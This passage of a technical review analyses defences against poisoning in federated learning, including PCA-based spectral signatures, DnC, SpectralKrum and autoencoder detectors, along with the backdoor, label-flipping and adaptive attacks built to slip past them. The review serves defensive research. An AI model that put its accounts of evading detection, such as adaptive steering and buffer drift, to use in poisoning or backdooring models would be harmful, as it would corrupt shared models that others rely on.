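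$$\Sigma = (1-\varepsilon)\Sigma_H + \varepsilon\Sigma_M + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,\delta\delta^\top$$

The last term adds $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\lVert\delta\rVert^2$ to the variance along $\delta$, which is the amount given earlier for the gap between the groups. It adds no variance in directions perpendicular to $\delta$.

Suppose 20% of the updates are malicious and both groups vary in the same way around their averages. Within each group, the variance is 4 in the most variable direction and 1 along $\delta$, which is another principal direction of the honest updates. The variance of all updates together along $\delta$ is then $1 + 0.16\lVert\delta\rVert^2$. Once the displacement is greater than about 4.3, this exceeds 4 and the top component points along the attack direction. If all malicious clients send the same vector, a displacement of 3.9 is enough, because their updates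 then add no variance in the other principal directions. If only 2% of the updates are malicious and they vary like the honest ones, the displacement has to exceed 12.4. A proof in *Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness* (2026) relies on the same effect, with malicious clients sending identical vectors and the top component lining up almost exactly with the attack direction.

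With a displacement of 6, the projection score works well. The malicious updates are centred at 4.8 along the top component and the honest ones at −1.2, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group, so the squared projections average about 24 for malicious clients and 2.4 for honest ones.

The residual score fails on the same data. The top component captures $\delta$, so subtracting the projection removes the difference between the groups, and the residuals vary equally in both. Flagging the largest residuals then amounts to choosing clients at random. If the attackers send identical vectors, the result is even worse, because their residuals are smaller than the honest ones and the server removes honest clients.

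With a displacement of 3, the attack direction has a variance of 2.44, so the top component is the honest direction, which has a variance of 4. The projection onto that component carries no information about the attack, and the residual contains the whole displacement. But the residual also includes the variation in every other direction. With 10,000 other directions of variance 1, the squared residual is about 10,000 and typically varies by about 140 from client to client, while the attack raises it by about 5. A residual score is useful only if the subspace captures most of the honest variation, so that little variation remains to hide the attack.

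If the server has updates from before the attack, it can fit PCA to them to keep the attack out of the subspace. An attack outside the honest directions then increases the residual, even with only one malicious client. An attack along the honest directions still leaves the residual unchanged.

### Spectral signatures

The projection score came to federated learning from work on backdoors in ordinary training, where one party holds all the data. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, scored training images rather than clients. They trained an image classifier on poisoned data and recorded each image's features from one of its later layers. For each class, they centred the features of all images with that label and found the top singular vector, which is the first principal component. They scored each image by its squared projection onto this vector. Then they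 deleted the highest-scoring images, 1.5 times as many as the assumed number of poisoned ones, and retrained the network from scratch.

They tested this on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class. To plant a backdoor, they added 250 or 500 images of another class, each mislabelled and carrying a small mark such as a coloured pixel. The method removed every poisoned image in nine of the 16 runs in their main results. In the worst run it missed 57 of 250, but the backdoor's success rate fell from 74.2% to 2.0%, compared with 1.2% for a network trained on clean data. Deleting 375 images to catch 250 always removes at least 125 clean ones, but accuracy on ordinary images stayed at 92% to 93%.

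The singular values that Tran and colleagues report agree well with the derivation above. For clean bird images, the largest singular value was 1,194. After they added mislabelled planes, the largest was 1,613 and the second largest was 1,207. Apparently, a new direction now had the largest singular value, and the original top direction was second with its value almost unchanged. In a second experiment, with cars labelled as cats, the largest value rose from 1,017 to 1,884, and the second largest was 1,031.

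They also prove a guarantee. Suppose the variance of each group is at most $\sigma^2$ in every direction. If

$$\lVert\delta\rVert^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon},$$

then some threshold on the projection exists that fewer than a share $\varepsilon$ of clean examples exceed and fewer than a share $\varepsilon$ of poisoned examples fall below. The proof has two main steps. The attack alone gives the direction of $\delta$ a variance of at least $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\lVert\delta\rVert^2$, so the top component $v$ must have at least this much. The variation within the groups can supply only $\sigma^2$ of it, and the rest has to come from the overlap between $v$ and $\delta$. Under the stated condition, this puts the two directions within about 35° of each other. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how much of any distribution can lie far from its mean, then separates the groups.

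In the example with 20% malicious updates and a largest variance of 4, the guarantee requires a displacement of about 11, although the attack direction becomes the top component at 4.3. The guarantee is also weaker than it seems when attackers are common. With 80 honest and 20 malicious clients, it would allow up to 15 honest clients to score above the threshold and up to three malicious ones to score below it.

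The method depends on a good choice of vectors. It failed on raw pixels, which vary so much between images that the small mark made little difference. It worked on learned features because a mark that predicts the label is useful to the network, and training amplifies it. When Tran and colleagues increased the variation among clean examples by merging cats and dogs into one class, the method still removed every poisoned image added to that class. An attacker can also deliberately make poisoned images harder to separate from clean ones. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) reports a test with 100 poisoned images among 800, where the poisoned images' features barely differed from those of clean images. The method flagged 135 images for each pair of classes, and for most pairs none of them was poisoned.

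*SCRUB-FL* (2026) applies spectral signatures to federated learning by having each client score its own training images. This could help an honest client that has collected poisoned data, but a malicious client can skip the check. The server has to score the updates to catch malicious clients.

### Divide-and-conquer

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2021), in *Manipulating the Byzantine*, apply the projection score to updates in a defence called divide-and-conquer (DnC). The server needs an assumed number of malicious clients, $m$, and a factor $c$ that sets how many clients to remove for each assumed attacker. In each round it takes these steps:

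1. Choose $b$ of the model's $d$ parameters at random and keep only those entries of every update.
2. Subtract the average of the shortened updates from each one.
3. Find the top singular vector $v$ and score each client by $s_i = \langle x_i - \mu, v\rangle^2$, where $x_i$ is the shortened update and $\mu$ the average.
4. Remove the $c \cdot m$ clients with the highest scores.
5. Repeat with new random parameters, and average the full updates of the clients that survived every repetition.

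Shejwalkar and Houmansadr subsample the parameters because they estimate that a singular value decomposition takes on the order of $d^3$ operations for $d$ parameters, which is too many for a model with millions of them. With only 50 updates, a server could use every parameter and get the same projections from a 50-by-50 table of dot products between updates. But random sampling also prevents attackers from knowing which parameters the server will examine.

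Subsampling works best against attacks that change many parameters. Label flipping mostly changes two output nodes, which have 1,026 of ResNet18's roughly 11 million parameters, so a random sample of 10,000 parameters includes only about one of them on average. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr tested DnC against untargeted model poisoning, which changes the whole update, so their results don't show whether it can find a label-flipping client.

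DnC also removes the same number of clients whether or not there is an attack. With 50 clients, $m = 10$ and $c = 1$, it drops ten in every round. This does little harm on IID data, where the remaining 40 updates carry nearly the same information. Repeating the filter makes evasion harder but can remove more clients, because a client is kept only if it passes on every draw of parameters. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr used $b = 10{,}000$ and a single draw, so they did not test the benefit of repeating the draw.

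### Attackers who know the defence

The malicious clients in these experiments all send the same vector, the average honest gradient plus a multiple $\gamma$ of a harmful direction. That direction is the negative of the average gradient, of its signs, or of each parameter's standard deviation. The attackers search for the largest $\gamma$ that will get past the defence. If they don't know which defence the server uses, they can limit the malicious vector's distance from the other updates instead. The min-max attack keeps it no farther from any other update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other. The min-sum attack limits the sum of its squared distances to the honest updates.

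Shejwalkar and Houmansadr designed an adaptive attack on DnC. The attackers know the algorithm and every honest gradient, but not which parameters DnC randomly chooses, and they look for the largest $\gamma$ at which DnC keeps all their updates. The table compares the resulting loss of accuracy, in percentage points, with the loss when an attack designed for the best earlier defence was used against that defence. In all cases the data were IID and 20% of the clients were malicious. Purchase is a dataset of shopping records with 100 classes, and AlexNet and VGG11 are image classifiers.

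| Data and model | Accuracy of DnC without attack | Loss, best earlier defence | Loss, DnC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet | 67.6% | 36.8 | 6.1 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG11 | 75.5% | 32.5 | 6.3 |
| Purchase | 92.0% | 3.4 | 1.8 |
| MNIST | 96.2% | 2.5 | 1.9 |

The CIFAR-10 results are strong evidence for DnC on IID data. The MNIST difference is small, but *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) calls MNIST intrinsically robust, so it is a poor test of any defence. When the server picked only ten of the 50 CIFAR-10 clients per round, the adaptive attack reduced DnC's accuracy by 3.4 points with AlexNet and 4.1 with VGG11. It reduced the accuracy of the best earlier defences by 14.0 and 8.7 points, respectively.

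DnC can limit the harm even when it misses some malicious updates. On CIFAR-10 with AlexNet, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr found that adaptive attackers got past the filter only by staying close to the honest average, where they did little damage. In the worked example, if 20% of the clients keep their displacement below 4.3 to avoid becoming the top component, they move the round's average by at most 0.2 × 4.3 = 0.86, which is less than half the honest updates' standard deviation of 2 in their most variable direction. But the adaptive attack optimises only the size of the perturbation and picks its direction from a short list, so a stronger attack may exist.

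### DnC when clients differ

DnC did much worse on FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters in which each of 3,400 clients holds one person's writing. The server drew 60 clients per round, and accuracy without an attack was 86.6%. Attackers who knew the honest gradients reduced accuracy by 79.3 points with the min-sum attack, to 7.3%, and by 78.6 points with the adaptive attack. The honest gradients point in many directions, so attackers can change their updates a lot without standing out along the top component.

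Attackers who had to estimate the honest gradients from their own data lowered accuracy by at most 12.7 points. Assuming that attackers don't know the honest gradients is more realistic for a large federation, though attackers with representative data can make better estimates. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr also tried resampling, which is supposed to make non-IID updates more alike before the server filters them. It increased the maximum accuracy loss from 12.7 to 79.1 points because it increases the number of malicious updates that the server processes.

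In *SoK*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) independently tested 17 defences, using ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and a smaller network on MNIST. The table gives the final percentage accuracy, averaged over eight model poisoning attacks. Clients trained for one or several local passes per round, and the non-IID splits used α = 0.5.

| Data and training | Plain averaging, IID | DnC, IID | Plain averaging, non-IID | DnC, non-IID |
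|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one pass | 71.2 | 95.1 | 47.0 | 66.1 |
| MNIST, several passes | 75.1 | 97.6 | 56.5 | 74.5 |
| CIFAR-10, one pass | 57.4 | 75.2 | 51.1 | 52.3 |
| CIFAR-10, several passes | 63.5 | 76.5 | 56.8 | 75.4 |

On non-IID CIFAR-10 data, DnC was barely better than no defence with one local pass, but with several passes it did almost as well as on IID data. Zhang, Liu and colleagues suggest that longer local training evens out small deviations and amplifies significant ones, which makes attackers easier to detect. The projection score can therefore still work on non-IID data, but an operator can't assume that a result from one training schedule will hold for another.

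The benchmark also covers seven data poisoning and backdoor attacks, including label flipping. Under DnC, these attacks succeeded on average on 17.6% of the targeted CIFAR-10 images and 53.2% of the targeted MNIST images. The rates were lower under Multi-Krum, which averages several updates chosen by Krum's distance criterion, at 8.6% and 32.5%. These attacks need to change only a small part of the model's behaviour, and they may not produce enough variance to determine the direction of the top component. DnC was also slow, taking 735 times as long as plain averaging on the small MNIST network.

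### Choosing how many to remove

A server that uses DnC has to guess the number of attackers. A related method from robust statistics, iterative filtering, instead removes updates whose projection onto the top component exceeds a threshold, recomputes the component and repeats. Recomputing helps if two groups of attackers push in different directions, because the second group may become visible only after the first is removed. But *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (Lee, Kolluri and colleagues, 2025) points out that the usual threshold is a constant calculated from the variance of honest updates. A server that has never observed a clean round doesn't know that variance.

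Their algorithm, RandEigen, replaces the threshold with a check on whether the procedure has converged, and finds the top component with a fast randomised method. Its running time is roughly proportional to the number of updates times the number of parameters, so it can process full updates. Lee and colleagues report that it countered all ten attacks they tried and reduced accuracy by at most 2 points when there was no attack. Their theory requires fewer than 1 in 12 updates to be malicious, though in experiments the method also worked when 20% were. They warn that it only limits how far attackers can shift the average in each step, and that an attack might succeed through small shifts.

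The theoretical support is also weaker for federated learning than for training images. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr adapt Tran and colleagues' guarantee to gradients, but it applies to whole distributions rather than samples from them. The finite-sample version requires a number of examples $n$ that grows with $d \log n / \varepsilon$, where $d$ is the number of parameters and $\varepsilon$ is the fraction of malicious clients. With 10,000 parameters and 20% malicious clients, that means at least tens of thousands of updates, while a round has perhaps 50. The evidence for DnC is therefore mainly experimental.

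### A subspace built from past rounds

*SpectralKrum* (Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) uses the residual score. The server fits PCA to the last 50 aggregates, which are the combined updates it applied to the shared model. These should contain less poison than individual updates because they have already passed through the defence. If the server fitted PCA to the current round's updates, attackers could shape the subspace.

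In each round, the server centres the stored aggregates and discards the longest 10% and the shortest 10%. It runs PCA on the remaining 40, computes the residual of every aggregate in the buffer, and sets the threshold at the 98th percentile of these residuals. The server then projects the new updates into the subspace and applies Krum's distance criterion to their coordinates. With ten clients and two assumed attackers, it selects the six updates closest to their neighbours. It drops any selected update whose residual exceeds the threshold and averages the rest. If none passes, it keeps the one with the smallest residual. The result replaces the oldest aggregate in the buffer.

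The published settings call for 50 principal components, but 40 aggregates can supply at most 40. According to the description, the server falls back on the median of each parameter when it can't find enough components, so it would use the median in every round. The reported results differ from those for the median, so the program presumably used fewer than 50 components.

Tripathi and colleagues tested the defence on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients and α = 0.1, which leaves some clients with only a few classes. The server picked ten clients per round, and the results below are for two malicious clients. The model was a small network with about 10,000 parameters. The attacks included sign flipping, label flipping, in which each class took the label of the next one, and a backdoor. Two further attacks targeted the subspace:

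- Buffer drift adds a small, slowly growing push to otherwise honest updates, so that the stored aggregates gradually turn towards the attack.
- Adaptive steering estimates the subspace, splits a harmful update into the parts inside and outside it, and rescales the outside part so that the residual matches the threshold.

The "min-max" attack in these tests is simpler than the one described above because it subtracts a fixed multiple of the standard deviation from the average of the honest updates, without searching for the largest multiple that will pass. The table gives percent accuracy averaged over all training rounds. Trimmed mean discards the largest and smallest values of each parameter before averaging. DnC-PMF also filters by projection, but it is not the DnC algorithm of Shejwalkar and Houmansadr.

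| Attack | SpectralKrum | Multi-Krum | DnC-PMF | Trimmed mean | Geometric median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.5 | 51.7 | 51.6 | 55.2 | 57.8 |
| Sign flipping | 49.7 | 50.9 | 50.9 | 49.1 | 52.1 |
| Label flipping | 39.0 | 50.4 | 50.5 | 55.8 | 57.1 |
| "Min-max" | 48.7 | 50.8 | 50.9 | 51.8 | 56.4 |
| Backdoor | 47.2 | 50.7 | 51.2 | 55.5 | 57.5 |
| Buffer drift | 47.5 | 47.5 | 49.8 | 53.2 | 54.7 |
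| Adaptive steering | 49.7 | 51.0 | 51.1 | 45.2 | 39.6 |

Tripathi and colleagues' results don't support their claim that *SpectralKrum* matches or exceeds DnC-PMF and Multi-Krum under the two attacks on the subspace. It is behind DnC-PMF in every row, and it leads Multi-Krum by less than a tenth of a point under buffer drift. It clearly beats trimmed mean and the geometric median under adaptive steering, but the residual check probably contributed little to that result, because the attack is built to pass it. Multi-Krum did slightly better using distances alone, so the selection by distance probably kept the attackers out.

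The defence did worst against label flipping, scoring 11 points below Multi-Krum and 18 below the geometric median. Tripathi and colleagues explain that flipped labels and "min-max" perturbations produce updates that stay inside the honest subspace, so the residual does not reveal them. This fits the ResNet18 measurements by Jebreel and colleagues, in which flipping labels hardly changed the direction of the whole update. But an uninformative score should only fail to help, and the defence did much worse than distance-based selection without a subspace. Either the projection discarded information that Multi-Krum could use, or the threshold removed useful honest updates.

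The backdoor row shows only that the model kept its accuracy on ordinary inputs. Tripathi and colleagues don't give success rates for the trigger, so the row isn't evidence that the defence kept the backdoor out. *SpectralKrum* was also the slowest method, at 1.3 seconds per round compared with 8 milliseconds for Multi-Krum.

### A threshold from averages

The low accuracy without an attack, 44.5%, suggests that the defence interferes with normal training. One likely cause is that the server calibrates the threshold on aggregates but applies it to individual updates. Averaging cancels much of each client's deviation from the subspace. If six clients' deviations are independent and equally large, their average is shorter by a factor of $\sqrt{6}$, or about 2.4, so when the average has a residual of 4, a typical honest client has one of about 10. A threshold near the top of the range for averages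 would then reject nearly every honest client, and the server would often fall back on a single update. Strongly non-IID data make this worse, because individual clients deviate more.

The residuals in the buffer are also too small because PCA fits the subspace to those same aggregates. With almost as many components as aggregates, most of these aggregates have residuals close to zero, however large the residuals of new updates are.

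The buffer may correct part of the error. When the server falls back on one update, that update enters the buffer unaveraged and can have a large residual. The 98th percentile of 50 values is close to the second largest, so two such entries could raise the threshold enough to let more clients through. The threshold would then depend on a few unusual rounds rather than on how honest clients normally vary. Krum, which always keeps one update, reached only 26.8% without an attack, so *SpectralKrum* probably kept several updates in many rounds. Tripathi and colleagues don't report how many clients passed the check, which would settle the question. A server could avoid the mismatch by storing individual updates accepted in earlier rounds and calibrating the threshold on those left out of the PCA fit.

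## How does an autoencoder score a client's update?

The residual measures how much of an update a server loses when it describes the update by a few coordinates. An autoencoder produces the same kind of score with a neural network in place of the linear projection. Its first part, the encoder, turns an update $x$ into a much shorter vector $z$, the code. Its second part, the decoder, turns the code back into a vector $\hat{x}$ of the original length. The reconstruction error is the squared distance between the two:

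$$\text{Err}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2$$

Before scoring any client, the server trains the network to minimize the average error on a set of updates it assumes are clean. The code is too short to store every number in an update, so the network has to rely on regularities. Suppose a model has two parameters, and both changed by the same amount in every training update. A single code number is then enough, because the encoder can average the two changes and the decoder can output that average twice. The update (0.3, 0.3) comes back unchanged, with an error of zero, while (0.3, −0.1) comes back as (0.1, 0.1), with an error of 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. But (30, 30) also gets an error of zero, although it is a hundred times as large as the first update. The error measures departures from the usual pattern, so a huge update that fits the pattern can pass.

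### Why a linear autoencoder learns the PCA subspace

The network in this example is linear, and a linear autoencoder does the same job as PCA. Suppose the updates are centred, the encoder multiplies them by a matrix $A$ with $k$ rows, and the decoder multiplies the code by a matrix $B$ with $k$ columns. The rebuilt update is $BAx$. Whatever the code is, this is a combination of the $k$ columns of $B$, so all reconstructions lie in one subspace of at most $k$ dimensions. The closest point to $x$ in that subspace is its projection $Px$, and the best encoder for a given decoder is the one that produces it. By Pythagoras' theorem, the total error over the training updates is then

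$$\sum_i \lVert x_i - Px_i\rVert^2 = \sum_i \lVert x_i\rVert^2 - \sum_i \lVert Px_i\rVert^2$$

The first sum on the right does not depend on the network, so training minimises the error by maximising the second sum, which is the variance that the subspace captures. The subspace that captures the most variance is the span of the first $k$ principal components. Once training reaches this minimum, the reconstruction error equals the squared residual.

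With the component (0.6, 0.8) from the earlier example, the encoder turns (5, 10) into the code 11, and the decoder turns 11 into (6.6, 8.8). The difference is (−1.6, 1.2), so the error is 4, the same as the squared residual found before. If the encoder doubled the code and the decoder halved its output, the reconstruction would be the same. So the individual code numbers of a linear autoencoder need not match the individual principal components, even though the subspace is the same.

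A linear autoencoder also has the weaknesses of the residual score. It cannot detect an attack that lies inside the subspace, and an attack outside it has to stand out from all the honest variation that the code leaves out. A test on MNIST in *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (Wehbi, Arisdakessian and colleagues, 2026) suggests that making the network non-linear does not automatically help. Ten of 30 clients planted a backdoor, and PCA produced no clear clusters. Projection pursuit, which is also linear, separated the two groups by looking for directions in which the updates have heavy tails instead of a large variance. PCA apparently failed because it maximises variance rather than because it is linear. An autoencoder trained on squared error also gives priority to directions with large variance, so a backdoor that adds little variance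 tends to end up in the reconstruction error, mixed with everything else the code leaves out.

### What non-linear layers add

Autoencoders used in practice apply a non-linear function between layers, usually the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. This lets the reconstructions lie on a curved surface instead of a flat subspace.

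Suppose honest updates with two parameters lie on a circle of radius 1 around the origin. PCA with one component leaves an average squared error of 0.5, because no single direction describes the updates well. A non-linear autoencoder can use the angle as its code and rebuild almost every point on the circle accurately. If a client then sends (0, 0), PCA rebuilds it perfectly, so the most unusual update in the round gets the lowest error. The autoencoder can only output points near the circle, so its error is about 1.

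Whether honest updates lie near a curved surface has to be tested empirically. Non-linear networks are also harder to fit. They need enough training updates to learn the surface's shape, and a very flexible network may also learn to reconstruct updates it should flag.

### A short vector in place of the update

A client's full update can also be too large to use as the autoencoder's input. A first layer of 64 units that takes all 11 million parameters of ResNet18 as input would need about 700 million weights. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *Abnormal Client Behavior Detection in Federated Learning*, therefore use a surrogate vector, a short vector that stands for the full update. They suggest either sampling parameters at random or taking those of one layer, and their experiment combines the two by sampling 3,000 weights at random from the last convolutional layer.

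The shared model was an image classifier with two convolutional layers, a layer of 1,024 units and an output layer for 62 characters. The surrogate vector covers about a third of the 32 × 32 × 9 = 9,216 weights in the last convolutional layer, and at most 0.3% of the whole model's parameters. The model has roughly 0.9 to 1.7 million parameters, depending on how the convolutions treat the edges of the image.

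This is enough to detect an attack that changes every weight. If a client adds independent noise everywhere, any 3,000 weights will show it as well as any others. But the sample can miss an attack on a few parameters. The surrogate vector contains none of the 63,550 parameters in the output layer, where Jebreel and colleagues found that label flipping is easiest to see. The server also has to sample the same positions for every client in every round, because each input of the autoencoder corresponds to one particular weight. With DnC, the server can draw new positions at any time.

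The autoencoder has four hidden layers with 64, 32, 32 and 64 units, ReLU activations and an output of 3,000 numbers. It has about 392,000 parameters to train, and Li and colleagues do not report how many updates they trained it on. At 20 clients per round, even 100 clean rounds would supply only 2,000 updates. Li and colleagues used dropout to limit overfitting, switching off a random 20% of units at each training step.

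If the output layer is linear, as is usual, every reconstruction is a fixed vector plus a linear combination of 64 other fixed vectors. All reconstructions therefore lie in a flat 64-dimensional space, and the squared error is at least the update's squared distance from that space, whatever the ReLU layers do. Suppose an attacker adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every weight. About 2,936 of the noise's 3,000 dimensions lie outside the space, which adds roughly 29 to the squared error. This makes additive noise easy to detect, and a linear residual would catch it for the same reason.

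### From an error to a weight

Li and colleagues convert the errors into an anomaly score for each client $k$, using the smallest error in the round as the reference:

$$A_k = \frac{1 + \text{Err}(w_k)}{1 + \min_j \text{Err}(w_j)}$$

The client with the smallest error gets a score of 1 and everyone else gets more. A credit score then replaces the usual weight in the average:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{n_k A_k^{-L}}{\sum_j n_j A_j^{-L}}$$

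Here $n_k$ is the client's number of examples and $L$ sets how strongly the server penalises a high anomaly score. The experiment used $L = 2$.

Suppose three clients have equally many examples and errors of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9. Their anomaly scores are 1, 1 and 1.9/1.1 = 1.73. Raising 1.73 to the power −2 gives 0.335, so the weights are 1/2.335, 1/2.335 and 0.335/2.335, or about 0.43, 0.43 and 0.14. Plain averaging would give each client 0.33, so the third client keeps more than 40% of its normal weight even though its error is nine times as large as the others'.

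The main reason is the 1 added to the numerator and denominator. It prevents division by zero when the best reconstruction is almost perfect, but it also moves the ratio toward 1 when the errors are well below 1. Without it, the third client would have an anomaly score of 9 and a weight of 0.006. The result also depends on the units. If all the errors were a hundred times as large, the third client's weight would be 0.007. Li and colleagues call the error a mean squared error, but their formula is a sum of squares. Dividing by 3,000 to get a mean would push all the anomaly scores in the example close to 1, making the weighted average nearly a plain average.

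A larger exponent reduces the suspect's weight further. With $L = 10$, the third client's weight falls to 0.002. The exponent matters most when clients have different amounts of data. If the suspect has ten times as many examples as each other client, it gets 63% of the total weight with $L = 2$ and 2% with $L = 10$. Li and colleagues therefore recommend a large exponent when one client has much of the data.

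Partial suppression can still limit an attacker. Suppose the third client adds a push of length $s$ that the autoencoder cannot rebuild at all, so that its error is $0.1 + s^2$. The push moves the model by $s/3$ under plain averaging, which grows without limit. Under the credit score with $L = 2$, the client's weight eventually falls faster than the push grows, so the movement peaks at about 0.135 when $s$ is about 0.7, and a push of 2 moves the model by less than 0.05. This limit applies only to changes that raise the error, so it does not apply to a push in a layer that the surrogate vector leaves out.

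Li and colleagues argue that their averaging converges whenever ordinary federated averaging does, because the credit scores add up to one. This is not convincing when some clients are malicious, because a client that moves uphill on the loss still has a positive weight, and making the weights add up to one does not cancel its effect.

They also tried a simpler version, which gives a client zero weight if its anomaly score is above the round's average. In the example the average is 1.24, so the third client gets zero weight. As printed, the rule leaves the other two clients' weights at one third each. The server would have to rescale them, or the averaged model's parameters would shrink by a third.

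### The first test on handwriting

Li and colleagues tested both versions on FEMNIST, the non-IID handwriting data described earlier, which averages 229 images per writer. The server picked 20 writers per round, and each trained for 20 passes over their own images. Six of the 20 behaved abnormally by flipping signs, adding Gaussian noise, or running gradient ascent, which changes the model to increase the loss on their data.

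The version that excludes clients did almost as well as plain averaging without any attackers. Under sign flipping, the detection approach beat the geometric median, the best of the robust rules Li and colleagues compared, by at least 10% in accuracy. Krum and trimmed mean did worse, which they attribute to differences between clients.

The comparison supports excluding clients over limiting them, at least for attacks this crude. The sign-flipping clients reverse the model's weights, not just the changes from local training. If a weight was 0.50 before local training and 0.51 after it, reversing only the change would give 0.49, but reversing the weight gives −0.51. Over the whole model, this moves a client's weights away from their correct values by twice the length of the model's weight vector. Honest writers' models differ from each other by far less. The paper measures only the shared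 model's accuracy, so it doesn't report how many honest writers the server excluded.

### What a variational autoencoder changes

The next version of the detector uses a variational autoencoder (VAE). Its encoder outputs two numbers for each position $j$ in the code, a mean $\mu_j$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_j$. The network then draws the code at random, $z_j = \mu_j + \sigma_j \epsilon_j$, where $\epsilon_j$ comes from a standard normal distribution, and the decoder rebuilds the update from this sample. Bellafqira, Coatrieux and colleagues, in *FedCAM*, give the quantity that training maximises. With the sign reversed, it is a loss with two terms:

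$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(x \mid z)\big] + D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(z \mid x)\,\Vert\,p(z)\big)$$

The first is the reconstruction term. If the decoder describes each parameter by a normal distribution with a fixed variance $s^2$, it equals the average of $\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 / 2s^2$ plus a constant, so it is the squared error again on a different scale. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It compares the code distribution for this update, $q(z \mid x)$, with a standard normal distribution, $p(z)$, and works out as

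$$D_{\text{KL}} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_j \left(\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma_j^2\right)$$

A code position with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 adds nothing to the divergence, but it carries no information about the update. A position with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5 adds 2.3. Training will move a position to these values only if doing so lowers the reconstruction term by more than 2.3.

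Sampling also forces neighbouring codes to produce similar updates, because the decoder receives a slightly different code each time. An ordinary autoencoder with enough capacity can memorise each training update by assigning it an isolated code, leaving the space between the codes undefined. A VAE makes this harder, which should help a server that has few clean updates to train on.

Bellafqira and colleagues describe the VAE's reconstruction error as a probabilistic measure that is "more objective" than the error of an ordinary autoencoder or PCA. This overstates the difference for a detector that uses only the squared error. With a fixed variance, ranking clients by the probability of their updates given the code is the same as ranking them by squared distance, and the server still has to choose a threshold. The score is also slightly random, because the same update can get a different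 error on a second pass. The server can avoid this by averaging over several samples or decoding the mean $\mu$.

### The VAE detector of 2020

In their 2020 paper, Li and colleagues used a VAE with two hidden layers of 500 units and a code of 100 numbers. The input is again a surrogate vector, which the server makes by sampling the update at random. The server no longer uses credit scores. It computes every client's reconstruction error, removes the clients whose error is above the mean for that round, and averages the remaining updates.

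The average error rises with the number of malicious clients, so the server can use it as a threshold without knowing that number, which Krum and DnC require. Suppose honest updates have errors of about 1 and malicious ones about 5. Among 100 clients, the average is about 1.8 if 20 are malicious and about 3 if 50 are, and either threshold separates the two groups. In a round without attackers, the server still removes every honest client whose error is above the average.

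The experiments covered MNIST, FEMNIST and Sentiment140, a collection of tweets labelled positive or negative. Between 20 and 50 of the 100 clients were malicious. They flipped signs, added noise or planted the digit or tweet backdoor described earlier. The detector's F1 scores ranged from 0.87, for the backdoor on FEMNIST, to 1.00.

Very different results can produce an F1 score of 0.87. If 30 of 100 clients are malicious, the server gets this score by removing all 30 along with nine honest clients, which loses some useful data. It gets the same score by removing only 23 malicious clients and no honest ones. That leaves seven attackers in the average, and a backdoor that relies on model replacement may need only a few.

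These are good results for an early detector, and they include non-IID data, which most of the PCA evidence lacks. But the attacks tested were relatively easy for it to detect. Noise and reversed signs affect the whole update vector, so a random sample of its entries is enough to reveal them. The digit backdoor uses model replacement, which enlarges the update and so tends to raise its reconstruction error. Li and colleagues did not test plain label flipping, in which a client relabels its sevens as fives, trains normally and typically sends an update of ordinary size. They also did not test an adaptive attacker, though they do offer a theorem about small deviations.

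Later tests of the same idea used even cruder attacks. *FREPD* (Gu, He and colleagues, 2021) also trains a VAE on randomly sampled surrogate vectors. It keeps the average error as a threshold and adds a second test, based on a probability distribution fitted to the errors of updates assumed to be clean. In its experiments, sign-flipping clients multiply the reversed update by four, the noise has a standard deviation of 20, and same-value clients set every number in the update to 100. Most weights in a trained network are well below 1, so a server could catch the noise and same-value attacks by measuring the length of each vector. Those two attacks therefore reveal little about what the VAE contributes.

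### Telling the detector which round it is

Honest updates are usually large at first and shrink as the model converges. Suppose honest clients deviate from each other by about 1 in round 5 and by about 0.1 in round 100. A deviation of 0.5 is then normal in round 5 and suspicious in round 100, but a detector trained on all rounds together will accept it in both, because its training data includes many honest deviations of 0.5.

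A conditional VAE can deal with this because its encoder and decoder both receive an extra input $y$ alongside the update or the code. The loss has the same two terms as before, with every distribution now depending on $y$:

$$\mathcal{L}(x, y) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(x \mid z, y)\big] + D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(z \mid x, y)\,\Vert\,p(z \mid y)\big)$$

If $y$ is the round number, the network can learn how normal updates in round 5 differ from those in round 100. It also does not need to use part of its code to record how far training has progressed.

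Zhipin Gu and Yuexiang Yang proposed a detector of this kind, Fedcvae, in 2021. According to Bellafqira and colleagues, the server makes a surrogate vector for each client, subtracts the geometric median of the round's vectors from it, and passes the result through a conditional VAE, with the round number as the condition. The server does not train the network beforehand, so it needs no clean updates. Bellafqira and colleagues explain that a vector near the median ends up near zero after the subtraction and gets a reconstruction error near zero, while a vector far from the median gets a large error.

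If that account is complete, the neural network contributes very little. An untrained network with small random weights outputs numbers close to zero for almost any input, so the error is roughly the squared length of the input. Suppose the median is (0.2, 0.1). An honest client sends (0.25, 0.1), which becomes (0.05, 0) after the server subtracts the median, and the error is about 0.0025. A client that flips the signs of the median sends (−0.2, −0.1), which becomes (−0.4, −0.2), and the error is about 0.2. The server could compute both errors as squared distances from the median, without a network. The round number doesn't help either, because an untrained network hasn't learned how honest updates differ between rounds. Subtracting the median also removes any movement that all clients share, as Tolpegin and colleagues' subtraction of the average does, so a trained network would mainly use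 the round number to learn how the spread changes.

A score based on distance from the median is reliable only if most clients are honest, because otherwise the attackers can control where the median lies. Wehbi and colleagues mention the same requirement when they summarize a detector based on a conditional VAE.

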